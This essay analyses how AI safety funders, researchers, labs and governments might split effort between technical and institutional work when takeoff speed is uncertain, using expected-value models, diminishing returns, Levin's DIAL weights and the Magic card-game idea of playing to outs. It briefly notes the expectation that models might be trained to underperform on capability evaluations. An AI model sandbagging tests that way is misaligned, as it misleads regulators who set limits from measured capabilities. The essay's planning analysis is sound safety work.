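# Dividing AI safety effort between technical and sociotechnical work when takeoff speed is uncertain

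## Technical work, sociotechnical work and takeoff speed

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, which range from large-scale misuse to a permanent loss of human control. Technical work studies and modifies the AI systems, while sociotechnical work deals with the companies, laws and working practices around them. Money, talent and time are scarce, so anyone who wants to help must choose one or divide effort between them. A sensible division seems to depend on how quickly AI will go from automating AI research to far surpassing human experts, which nobody knows yet. Researchers call that period *takeoff*.

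### The kinds of work

Technical work is research and engineering on the AI systems themselves. In alignment training, engineers adjust a model so that it pursues the goals they intend. In interpretability research, researchers try to find out what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic study of how regulators might slow AI development, groups both with testing under safety research.

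Sociotechnical work treats safety as a property of AI systems together with the people, organisations and rules around them. A researcher might study whether human reviewers can keep up with an AI agent whose actions they must approve, or how competition pushes companies to release systems they do not fully trust. The computer scientist David Krueger justified such work in a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, by arguing that safety costs money and reduces performance, and that nobody has a proper incentive to provide enough of it because the benefit goes to everyone. His example is a developer who can earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, the expected death toll is 8,000, and almost all of that expected harm falls on people other than the developer.

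Krueger added that progress on alignment can make matters worse for a while. A badly aligned system is of little use, so companies don't deploy it. A somewhat better aligned one still fails in ways nobody understands, but it does many useful things, so companies have strong reasons to deploy it. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson have also defended a sociotechnical approach. Technical work is still needed, because a law that demands safe systems achieves little if nobody knows how to build one.

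Institutional work is the part of sociotechnical work that creates laws, agencies, audits, agreements and company rules, and trains staff. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes two examples for American regulation. Outside auditors with an employee's level of access would check how a company uses its computing power ("compute"), and a law would require the company to devote a minimum share of that compute to published safety research.

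Some work is both technical and sociotechnical. Engineers design evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, but a regulator may need the results before it can set a limit. The AI Futures Project wants governments to tighten or relax compute rules according to measured capabilities, and it expects that companies might train models to underperform on the tests. Detecting this is a technical problem, but it is also part of enforcing a government rule. Verification technology is hardware and software for checking that a data centre is running what its owner declared, and it has little use until a law or treaty requires the declaration. The total effort counted as technical depends on how these items are classified.

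### When takeoff starts, how long it lasts and whether it jumps

People often confuse three things when they talk about AI arriving fast. *Timelines* are about how long it will be until takeoff begins. *Takeoff speed* is about how long takeoff lasts. *Continuity* is about whether capabilities rise without gaps or jump from one level to a much higher one. A takeoff could begin next year and last a decade, or begin in twenty years and last a month.

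AI progress can be continuous and still fast. The essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which rises steeply but without sudden jumps. The essay discusses the researcher Tom Davidson's forecast, in which progress is continuous. He predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. *Takeoff speeds and discontinuities* breaks the question of fast or slow takeoff into four disagreements, including whether AI will improve itself in a feedback loop and whether capabilities will jump near the human level even without one.

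Writers define "fast" and "slow" takeoff differently. In *Superintelligence*, as the research group AI Impacts summarises it, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, instead called takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An economy growing at 3% a year needs more than 23 years to double, while doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test would therefore still bring the fastest economic change in history, and Bostrom would probably have called it moderate. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that slow takeoff is likelier, because somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful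 AI first, and that version would already transform the world.

The test is weak for this purpose because it measures the economy, which may lag behind the technology. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but remains a small part of total output until it is close to transformative. World output then rises sharply, so the test indicates a fast takeoff even though institutions had years to watch the technology develop.

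The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures takeoff directly by capabilities, starting from the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. A later milestone is the Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In its regulatory proposals, the group puts the time between the two at 1.5 years if nobody deliberately slows down. Gan built a scenario around that figure, although the group had offered it "for the sake of example" and stressed how uncertain it was. Gan notes that published forecasts for the same interval have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

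Here, "fast" means a takeoff that lasts weeks to about a year, and "slow" means one that lasts several years, unless a source defines the words otherwise. The 18-month example falls between the two.

Takeoff speed depends mostly on whether each improvement in AI speeds up the next. In the AI Futures Project's model, a fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of AI capabilities to take less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, five doublings take about 20 months. If each takes 20% more, they take about 45. Which case holds depends on whether AI systems get better at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the group calls research taste, faster than good ideas for experiments become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

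### Why an early takeoff is often a fast one

The same facts about AI research influence both when takeoff starts and how long it lasts. If AI systems acquire research taste easily, they automate research sooner and improve faster afterwards. So an early start is some evidence of a short takeoff.

Growth in compute pushes the same way. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that compute, labour and other inputs will soon grow more slowly as the industry meets limits on chips, energy and investment. An Automated Coder that arrives before the slowdown would have a rapidly growing supply of chips. In Gan's equations, research speed rises with the square root of compute, compute doubles every six months, and takeoff lasts 18 months. If compute stopped growing when the Automated Coder arrived and everything else stayed the same, a rough estimate from the same equations is that takeoff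 would last about 32 months. A difference of this size would matter a good deal to a legislature, though Gan does not report the 32-month case and the square root is an assumption.

An early takeoff can still be slow, and some people, including OpenAI head Sam Altman in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, have considered this the safest combination. The 2023 essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case without fully endorsing it. Its main technical argument is about *compute overhang*, a stock of available chips that a new method could suddenly exploit. If AI reaches the critical level early, the stock is small and progress has to wait for more chips. If it gets there late, after years of chip production or a moratorium on large training runs, developers could make a sudden leap. The initial stock of chips and the growth rate of the supply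 therefore have opposing effects on takeoff speed, and nobody can say in general which matters more.

The essay's other argument was that companies could coordinate more easily in 2023 than later, because the few leading laboratories were all Western. That premise is much weaker now. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project now estimates that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival.

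A reader replied beneath the essay that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because technology mostly determines the speed. Krueger's objection in *Sociotechnical AI safety* was about the overhang. He expects a much larger jump from removing humans than from spare hardware, because a team of people takes weeks to discuss results and decide what to do next, while an AI system might do the same in milliseconds. If he is right, much of takeoff's length depends on whether organisations keep people in the loop, which is at least partly a matter of rules. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* extends this idea to a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

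### Why speed bears on the choice

Institutions work at the speed of the people in them. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* points out that governments and international organisations need time to draft, approve and implement new measures. They also usually respond to events instead of anticipating them. Setting up an agency or negotiating a treaty takes months at best and often years. A government could see a problem, pass a law and correct its mistakes during a five-year takeoff, but it might not even finish a first draft of the law during a three-month one.

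Even 18 months may be less time than it seems. In Gan's scenario, capabilities rise slowly for about a year and then accelerate, so that AI covers the upper half of the distance from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI in the last three months. The curve has this shape because Gan assumes that research becomes ten times as fast over the period for the same compute. But any strong feedback loop produces a similar curve, and a legislature that waits for unmistakable evidence would start work near the end of the period.

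A fast takeoff also hurts technical work, because it leaves little time for experiments on very powerful systems, from which researchers would learn the most. So the fact that institutions need time doesn't settle where effort should go. Speed changes the division only if it reduces the value of one kind of work more than the other. Institutional work plausibly loses more, because laws need majority support and treaties need the agreement of other countries, while a laboratory can apply a new alignment method without anyone's permission and AI systems may be able to do part of the research.

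That reasoning applies less to measures that are simple or already in place. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already order companies to slow down with little preparation. It would prefer to cap each company's monthly risk, as judged by outside assessors, but this needs much more preparation because competent assessors must exist first.

### Who divides the effort

At least four kinds of people and organisations must choose between technical and sociotechnical work, and they have different resources to divide. An individual has one career and a particular set of skills, so most people have to put nearly all their effort into one kind of work. A funder can spread money across many projects and change the mix every year, but can only fund projects that someone is able to run.

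A laboratory's scarcest resource is compute. Gan models a laboratory as splitting its compute among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research, with illustrative shares of 45%, 50% and 5%. Compute is very useful for technical work but almost useless for negotiating a treaty, so a laboratory's decision about allocating compute differs from a funder's decision about allocating grants.

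A government can both spend its own money and change what laboratories do. One of the AI Futures Project's options would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. The group would start by requiring only about 5% for safety research, so that little would be lost if companies secretly used all of it to advance capabilities.

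All four also need to distinguish two questions. The total question is how a whole community should divide its effort between technical and institutional work. The marginal question is where the next researcher or the next million dollars should go, given what everyone else is already doing. The answers can differ because extra effort usually achieves less in a field that already receives a lot of it. In Gan's model, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that safety research receives. Raising that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by 21% of the rate at 5%. Raising it from 50% to 55% takes the same amount of extra compute but adds only about 8% of that rate. These figures depend on a curve that Gan assumed, since nobody has measured the real one.

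A funder who believes the ideal division is half and half could still give all of next year's budget to institutional work if that work now receives far less than half. Another funder who thinks institutional work deserves only a fifth of the total could make the same grants if its present share is a twentieth. Two people who argue about "more governance" or "more alignment research" may therefore disagree about the ideal division, the present division, or how quickly returns diminish.

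## Weighing possible worlds by probability and leverage

People who disagree about technical and institutional work mostly make the same calculation with different estimates. They list the ways takeoff could go, judge how likely each one is, and estimate their *leverage* in each, meaning how much a unit of effort improves the outcome if that scenario occurs. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on when to spend resources, recommends estimating probability and leverage separately, since a large difference in one can outweigh a difference in the other.

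The value of a kind of work is the sum, over all scenarios, of probability times leverage:

value = (probability of scenario 1 × leverage in scenario 1) + (probability of scenario 2 × leverage in scenario 2) + …

A project's expected value is the sum of its leverage in each scenario multiplied by that scenario's probability. The probabilities add up to 1. Leverage can be measured in any unit of success, such as the reduction in the risk of catastrophe per million dollars, because only the ratio between two kinds of work affects the choice. A project that achieves 10 units in a scenario with a probability of 20%, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 2 units, the same as a project that achieves 2 units in every scenario.

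### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers and assumes that takeoff is either fast or slow. A unit of technical work is worth 3 if takeoff is fast and 1 if it is slow. A unit of institutional work is worth 4 if takeoff is slow, because institutions then have time to use it. If takeoff is fast, the institutional work is worth 4r, where r is *retention*, the share of its slow-takeoff value that it keeps. Retention might be near 0 for a half-drafted law and near 1 for a rule that is already in force and needs no further decisions.

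Let p be the probability of a fast takeoff. Then:

technical work = 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

institutional work = 4rp + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 4p + 4rp

The two are equal when 6p − 4rp = 3, which gives the tie point:

p = 3 / (6 − 4r)

If institutional work keeps none of its value in a fast takeoff (r = 0), it has the same expected value as technical work when the probability of a fast takeoff is 0.5. This break-even probability rises to 0.6 when r is 0.25 and to 0.75 when r is 0.5. At r = 0.75 it reaches 1, so technical work equals institutional work only if a fast takeoff is certain. If r is higher still, institutional work is better at every probability, because even in a fast takeoff it is worth more than 3, the value of technical work there.

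Two people can therefore agree about takeoff speed and still recommend different work. Suppose both put the probability of a fast takeoff at 70%. If one believes that institutional work keeps a quarter of its value in a fast takeoff, technical work has the higher expected value, 2.4 against 1.9. If the other believes that it keeps half, institutional work has the higher expected value, 2.6 against 2.4. Evidence about how much value institutional work keeps might settle their disagreement, but more evidence about takeoff speed would not.

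Institutional work has an advantage of 3 in a slow takeoff (4 against 1), and technical work has an advantage of 3 − 4r in a fast one. More generally, the tie point is the slow-takeoff advantage divided by the sum of the two advantages, so readers can recalculate it for other values. With r at 0.25, lowering the fast-takeoff value of technical work from 3 to 2 moves the tie point from 0.6 to 0.75. Raising its slow-takeoff value from 1 to 2 instead moves the tie point to 0.5.

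### Why the answer is usually a division

So far the calculation gives an all-or-nothing answer because it assumes that the thousandth unit of effort achieves as much as the first. With p at 0.4 and r at 0.25, technical work is worth 1.8 and institutional work 2.8, so all researchers and funding should go to institutional work. Near the tie point, a small change in these estimates could reverse the entire allocation.

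Returns usually diminish instead, and a common assumption is that they are *logarithmic*, which means that each doubling of effort adds the same amount of value. An extra unit then achieves half as much in a field that is twice as large. The figures 1.8 and 2.8 now measure what a doubling of each kind of work is worth, and the value of one more unit is that figure divided by the effort already there. The best division makes the last unit equally valuable in both fields. If x is the share of technical work:

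1.8 / x = 2.8 / (1 − x), so x = 1.8 / 4.6 ≈ 0.39

About 39% of the effort goes to technical work and 61% to institutional work. The table below gives the tie point under constant returns, and the best technical share under logarithmic returns for two probabilities of a fast takeoff.

| Retention (r) | Tie point with constant returns | Technical share if p = 0.4 | Technical share if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
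| 0 | 0.50 | 43% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 39% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 36% | 52% |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 33% | 45% |

Retention matters much more to somebody who expects a fast takeoff, because it only counts in the worlds where takeoff is fast. Raising retention from 0 to 0.75 lowers technical work's share of effort by ten percentage points if the probability of a fast takeoff is 0.4, and by more than thirty if it is 0.8.

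Logarithmic returns also mean that moderate mistakes do little harm. Suppose a community assumes that p is 0.4 when 0.6 would have been the better estimate. It then gives technical work 39% of its effort instead of the ideal 50%. In the example, this does as much harm as losing about 2.4% of the total budget. Much larger errors do more harm, as does leaving a field almost empty.

The 39% is technical work's share of the total effort, but the best use of an extra dollar depends on how effort is divided now. If technical work now receives 70% of the effort, an extra dollar for institutional work achieves about 3.6 times as much as one for technical work (2.8/30 against 1.8/70).

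### Where the logarithm comes from

The logarithm has a better justification than convenience. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that it fits problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to within a factor of ten. In a separate essay, Cotton-Barratt derived it from a simple picture. Each problem has a hidden difficulty, and people solve it once they have spent that much effort, but not before. Since nobody knows the difficulty, it is reasonable to spread one's belief evenly over orders of magnitude, from a lowest plausible value x to a highest plausible value y. The chance of having solved the problem after z units of effort is then:

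chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

For a problem that needs somewhere between 100 and 10,000 researcher-years, going from 100 to 200 adds about 15 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from 4,000 to 8,000. One extra researcher-year adds an amount inversely proportional to the total already completed, so it adds 40 times as much at 200 as at 8,000.

Cotton-Barratt extended the argument from single problems to whole fields, with lobbying for a range of related policy changes as one possible example. If a field contains many problems whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude, and the hard ones are not systematically the most valuable, people will solve the easy ones first and total returns will be roughly logarithmic. He warned that this approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field.

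It also fails when part of a job has a large and predictable cost that must be paid before much can happen. Some institutional work is plausibly like this, because an audit agency needs legal powers, staff and access to companies before it can carry out a single audit. A tenth of the money would then achieve far less than a tenth as much. A small funder who applied the 39% rule to each year's grants might help start several agencies without giving any of them enough to operate.

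### Caution is a different reason to divide effort

The calculation divides money between the two kinds of work only because of diminishing returns. The 39% does not reflect caution, such as that of an investor who buys many different shares, because the calculation counts a gain of 2 as exactly twice as valuable as a gain of 1 and gives bad outcomes no extra weight.

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2023) imagines a donor with $200 and two charities. Each $100 does either one or two units of good, but the donor doesn't know which for either charity. The expected value of giving $100 to each is the average of the expected values of giving all $200 to one or to the other. An average can't exceed the larger value, so splitting is never strictly better for a donor who maximises expected value. It can be better only if returns diminish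 or if gifts to one charity change what the other can achieve.

Buchak nevertheless thinks a rational donor may be *risk-avoidant* and give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. This is a separate reason to split. With constant returns, p at 0.4 and r at 0.25, pure institutional work achieves 4 in a slow takeoff and 1 in a fast one, or 2.8 on average. A mix with 60% technical work achieves 2.2 in both. In one of Buchak's illustrations, the decision-maker in effect squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. This values pure institutional work at 1 + 0.6² × 3 = 2.08, so the safe mix is better, even though it achieves 0.6 less on average. Risk avoidance therefore leads to 60% technical work, whereas diminishing returns led to 39%.

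Even the 60% figure assumes that the two worlds are equally good before anyone does any safety work. Buchak points out that a cautious donor may prefer to give everything to one charity if it insures against an existing danger. Someone who expects the fast-takeoff world to be much worse could therefore put more than 60% of their effort into technical work.

James Snowden, who replied to Buchak's earlier work on risk, argues in *Should we give to more than one charity?* (2019) that donors should not be cautious in this way. He distinguishes choices that affect oneself from choices that affect others, and argues that the latter should maximise expected welfare. He accepts other reasons to give to several charities, but finds them most persuasive for large grant-making institutions. The example supports this last point, because only a large funder gives enough to run into diminishing returns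 on its own.

### Cotton-Barratt's case for early scenarios

In a 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt used logarithmic returns mainly to compare AI that arrives soon with AI that arrives later. This comparison is about timelines rather than takeoff speed, but the calculation is the same. "Soon" meant that people would first have to deal with roughly human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 20 years, and "later" meant in 20 to 70 years. At the time, almost everyone thought "later" was much more probable. Cotton-Barratt asked whether the "soon" scenario might still deserve more of the next unit of work.

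He began with the direct effect of a unit of work, on the assumption that it would neither attract nor displace anyone else's. Its value is the probability of facing the problem times the chance that the extra unit solves it. With logarithmic returns, that chance is proportional to n/W. Here W is all the relevant work people will do before they need a solution, and n measures how useful today's work is compared with work done close to the event. Dividing the value for the early problem by the value for the later one gives:

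value ratio = (p soon / p later) × (n soon / n later) × (W later / W soon)

Researchers at the institute gave a median estimate of 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, so early arrival seemed less than a quarter as likely as later arrival. Their median estimate for usefulness favoured work on the early problem by a factor of 1.5, because people have a better idea of what will help with a problem that is close. Their median estimate for total work was 10 times as much on the later problem, because a longer wait gives more people more time. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work was worth about three times as much when aimed at the early scenario, even though that scenario was less likely.

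Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that the assumption that today's work has no influence on future work was questionable. An early paper may attract students who later write papers of their own. So he also built a growth model at the opposite extreme, in which the total work on each problem grows exponentially and a 1% increase today leaves the total permanently 1% higher. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. A unit of work adds a larger percentage to a problem that has received less work so far. By the median estimate, the later problem had received three times as much work as the early one, so the ratio of the value of early work to that of later work is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. In this model, work on the later scenario is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one.

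Cotton-Barratt thought the true value was between 0.66 and 3.3. He concluded that neither kind of work was several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, and that the models weakly supported giving more attention to early scenarios. He thought work for the later scenario was mainly useful if it attracted more people, so the people doing it should aim to attract others.

He also suspected that people neglect early scenarios for a social reason: if AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, work aimed at that scenario will most likely look foolish afterwards, and few people want to spend twenty years on it. When a reader of Cotton-Barratt's *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a forum post announcing the report, asked what such work would be, he suggested studying the most likely AI designs, working on containment methods, and collecting data on human values in case AI systems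 could easily learn from the data.

The figure of 3.3 depends heavily on whose estimates are used. Individual estimates ranged from 1.4 to 30 for the ratio of total work and from 0.17 to 1.7 for the ratio of probabilities, and Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion. The figure depends just as much on how quickly returns diminish. If the value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the square root of total work, rather than to total work itself, the factor of 10 shrinks to about 3.2 and the 3.3 falls to 1.04, which is practically a tie.

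The estimates are also out of date, since "soon" in 2015 meant before 2035 and many researchers now expect human-level AI by then. The argument about total work still holds, and it also applies to takeoff speed. If a technical problem will receive three times as much work in a slow takeoff as in a fast one, and returns are logarithmic, an extra unit of work today has three times as much leverage in the fast case. This is one way to get the 3 and the 1 in the worked example. Others also contribute less institutional work in a fast takeoff, but an unfinished agency may be of no use, so the example needs a separate number for retention.

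Later models of when funders should spend also disagree. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate was at most 3%. In the model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate never exceeds 5%, even if AGI comes very early. According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, early work has a further advantage inside a laboratory because safety knowledge reduces the danger in every later month.

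### Levin's DIAL distribution

*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 essay by Trevor Levin on Multiplier, the blog of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, presents a version of the calculation that divides the future into periods instead of scenarios. Levin starts from the premise that people will make important decisions before powerful AI arrives, around its arrival and for years afterwards, including decisions about how to use what AI can do. He therefore asks when the important decisions will happen, and then how much a person's work can affect them in each period. He calls the result the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

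Levin relied on Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, for the importance of each period. Greenblatt's forecasts imply roughly a 25% chance that AI research is fully automated by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. But in conversation with Levin, Greenblatt endorsed a later distribution for the importance of the decisions: about 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after 2036.

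Levin then multiplied these shares by leverage. He gave work in worlds where the decisions come before 2029 a multiplier of 3, the two middle periods 1, and the period after 2036 one third. His reasons, taken from Greenblatt, were that if the decisions come soon, fewer people will be working on the problem and it is easier to see what would help. The products are 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, or about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% when rescaled to sum to 100%. The period before 2029, which had the smallest share, now has the largest, and the period after 2036 drops from first to last.

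Nearly all of this reversal comes from the multipliers, which Levin writes are quite possibly "totally wrong". He got them by "crudely repurposing" the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. He also writes that the arguments for more extreme ratios seem about as good as the arguments for milder ones. The table repeats his calculation with other multipliers and leaves Greenblatt's importance figures unchanged. Rows may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

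| Multipliers for the four periods | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (importance only) | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1/3 (Levin) | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1/2 | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% |
| 1, 2, 2, 1 | 10% | 34% | 28% | 28% |
| 1/3, 1, 1, 3 | 3% | 15% | 12% | 71% |

Forethought's views give the last two rows some support. It puts the highest leverage in the medium term for some kinds of work and more than ten years away for others, although it does not use these multipliers. If the period before 2029 gets a multiplier of 2 and the last period gets 0.5, the early period still comes first, but narrowly. The ranking therefore depends on numbers for which Levin offers weak evidence.

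Some decisions need much less precision. Levin gives the example of someone who could start a policy job in 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective through 2036. Work after 2036 is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If the person treats the end of 2033 as a deadline, the options tie, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness. With the importance figures alone, the degree wins by about 63 to 60, since it gives up the 15 before 2029 and multiplies the 45 between 2029 and 2036 by 1.4. With Levin's multipliers, the degree loses by about 61 to 87.

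In this example, taking the degree and skipping it tie when early work has 1.2 times the leverage of work in 2029–2036, because 15 × 1.2 + 45 = 63. Somebody who is sure the multiplier is at least 1.5 can skip the degree without deciding whether it is 2, 3 or 10. Levin doesn't conclude that nobody should take a master's, and he says he is not sure the AI safety field's present distribution of effort is far from the one his numbers imply.

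Levin's multipliers apply to a person's work in general, and his own example, a policy career, is institutional work. Giving early periods more weight therefore favours technical work only if early takeoffs are more often fast than later ones, and if institutional work loses more of its value in fast takeoffs than technical work does.

How much the choice of weights matters depends on how strongly early takeoff is correlated with fast takeoff. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the probability of a fast takeoff is 70% if takeoff comes before 2029, 50% in 2029–2032, 40% in 2033–2036 and 20% after that. The overall weight on fast takeoff is then 0.39 using Greenblatt's importance figures and 0.53 using the DIAL distribution. With a retention of 0.25, the best technical share in the worked example rises from 39% to 46%. Under constant returns, all the effort would still go to institutional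 work, because 0.53 is below the tie point of 0.6.

Combining the two calculations this way can count one advantage twice. Part of Levin's multiplier of 3 reflects how few people will have worked on the problem if AI comes soon. The example's 3 for technical work in a fast takeoff may reflect the same shortage. If it does, using both multipliers without removing the overlap from one of them will make the technical share too high.

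## Planning around unlikely routes to success

Someone who expects to fail in the most likely scenario may do better to prepare for an unlikely one where they could succeed. Players of the card game Magic: The Gathering call this "playing to your outs", where an *out* is an unlikely development that would allow success from a losing position. Some people in AI safety have adopted the phrase.

### Outs in a card game

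In the card game Magic, two players each try to reduce the other's life total to zero. *Playing Ahead, Playing Behind* (2015), a strategy article from the game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, describes a tournament game that Craig Jones was losing to Olivier Ruel. Jones held Char, a card that can damage either a creature or the opposing player. Killing Ruel's best creature was the obvious play but would only have delayed defeat by a few turns, so Jones aimed Char at Ruel instead. He then drew Lightning Helix, which dealt the last three points of damage he needed to win.

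In *Playing From Behind*, Jim Davis says that more than nine times in ten, Jones would have drawn something else and lost on the next turn. Davis still thinks the play was correct, because the cautious play, killing the creature, needed even more luck. Jones would then have needed a damage card to survive the next turn or two, followed by a strong creature of his own, while Ruel drew nothing useful for several turns.

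Wizards of the Coast compares four cases, depending on whether a player draws the one card that could save them and whether they have prepared for it. A player who doesn't draw the card loses either way, but one who does will probably win if prepared and probably lose if not. Preparing therefore has no downside, however unlikely the card is.

This only works if the position really is lost without the card. Suppose the out has probability q. Preparing for it adds G to the chance of winning if the out occurs, and takes C off that chance if it doesn't. Preparing is worthwhile when:

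q × G > (1 − q) × C

In the Magic example C is zero, so any positive q is enough. If ordinary play would sometimes have won, C is larger than zero. With q at 5% and G at 20 percentage points, preparation has to lower the chance of success by less than about 1.05 percentage points in the other 95% of cases. So Davis tells players to take the safer play when they can, and to gamble only when they are too far behind for the safer play to work.

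### From Magic to AI safety

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. He thought people would struggle to stay motivated when even doubling the chance of survival would leave it close to zero. He suggested that they aim to "die with dignity" instead, and measured dignity by the *log odds* of survival, a rescaling of probability in which doubling a tiny chance is a sizeable gain.

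In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI risk, took most of Yudkowsky's April Fools' Day post seriously because he had heard Yudkowsky make the same claims on other days. He objected to the slogan "death with dignity", which made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, but not to the goal of maximising the log odds of survival. When they discussed the post, Eli Rose had brought up "playing to your outs", a strategy from Magic: The Gathering. Ladish preferred its image of a player who knows the odds and keeps looking for a way to win.

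He thought the two slogans described the same strategy and differed only in mood. He also warned against waiting for one clever scheme, because nobody knows what all the "outs", or unlikely routes to success, are. Playing to outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them. His examples included alignment strategies that might work, talented researchers, and governance strategies that would gain time and weaken arms races. In the comments, he admitted that he knew of no outs yet but was working on things an out might require.

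### Two outs that favour different work

Ladish's examples include both technical and institutional work, and the reasoning can support either. Suppose two people expect a fast takeoff. One thinks technical researchers will run out of time. This person's out is a slow takeoff, which would give legislatures several years to use the laws and trained inspectors that institutional work had prepared. The other thinks institutions will be too slow to matter and hopes for an unexpectedly easy technical solution, such as an alignment method that a laboratory could apply within weeks.

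A reader of *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, a 2026 essay on preparing for minority outcomes, named a similar pair: alignment might prove much easier than expected, or progress might stall and leave a couple of extra decades. The extra decades concern timelines, not takeoff speed, but they too would give institutions time.

A route to success is worth planning around if more work would make success more likely, not just because it ends well. If alignment is so easy that laboratories have a 95% chance of success without further research, more research can add at most 5 percentage points. Technical researchers should plan around worlds where a solution is within reach but nobody will find it without looking. Similarly, early institutional work adds little in a slow takeoff if governments would use the extra years well anyway.

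*Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* also separates preparing for an outcome from making it likelier. Training inspectors is a way to prepare for a slow takeoff, while capping compute is meant to make a slow takeoff likelier. The halt to AI development that MIRI supports also belongs in the second category.

Work that helps in a slow takeoff and work that makes a slow takeoff more likely require different calculations. If inspectors add 20 percentage points to the chance of success in a slow takeoff, and a slow takeoff has a 5% chance, they add 1 point to the overall chance of success. Now suppose the chance of success is 50% in a slow takeoff and 10% in a fast one. A campaign that raises the probability of a slow takeoff from 5% to 7% adds 0.8 points to the overall chance, which is 2% of the 40-point difference.

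### When a long shot is the better choice

An unlikely route to success can deserve more effort than a likely scenario, because the expected value of work depends on how much it would help as well as on how likely the scenario is. If a route has a 5% chance of arising and work would raise the chance of success in that case by 20 percentage points, the work raises the overall chance of success by 1 point. Work that adds only 1 point in a scenario with a 60% chance raises the overall chance by 0.6 points.

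The long shot quickly loses this lead if its success also depends on other uncertain events. Suppose the institutional plan works only if takeoff is slow, the legislature passes the law and rival countries adopt similar rules. If the law and the foreign rules each have an independent 50% chance, the plan is worth a quarter of what it would be worth if it needed only a slow takeoff.

| Project | Chance that its conditions hold | Gain if they do | Overall gain |
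|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the likely scenario | 60% | 1 point | 0.6 points |
| Work on the out alone | 5% | 20 points | 1 point |
| Out plus one further condition at 50% | 2.5% | 20 points | 0.5 points |
| Out plus two further conditions at 50% | 1.25% | 20 points | 0.25 points |

A single condition with a 50% chance of being met is enough to reverse the ranking. Conditions lower a plan's value less when they tend to occur together. A crisis that frightens legislators in one country may frighten those in others, so if foreign rules have an 80% chance once the law has passed, the plan is worth 0.4 points instead of 0.25. The 20 points may also be an average that already accounts for laws failing to pass, in which case the planner shouldn't discount them again.

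Magic players may also need more than one unlikely event to win. *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, a 2025 review of essays including Ladish's, reports a comment by the Magic player Justis Mills that playing to his outs might mean relying on a 10% event followed by an independent 30% chance, or 3% altogether. The review raises the concern that the slogan encourages people to design complete routes to victory, which rarely go as planned. It suggests that more plans should aim at partial improvements, such as better interpretability or at least having talked to governments.

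Plans for likely scenarios can also depend on conditions that are easy to overlook. Jones's cautious play looked normal but required several lucky draws in a row. If the work in the 60% scenario is useful only if a laboratory adopts the results, and the chance of adoption is 50%, its expected value falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

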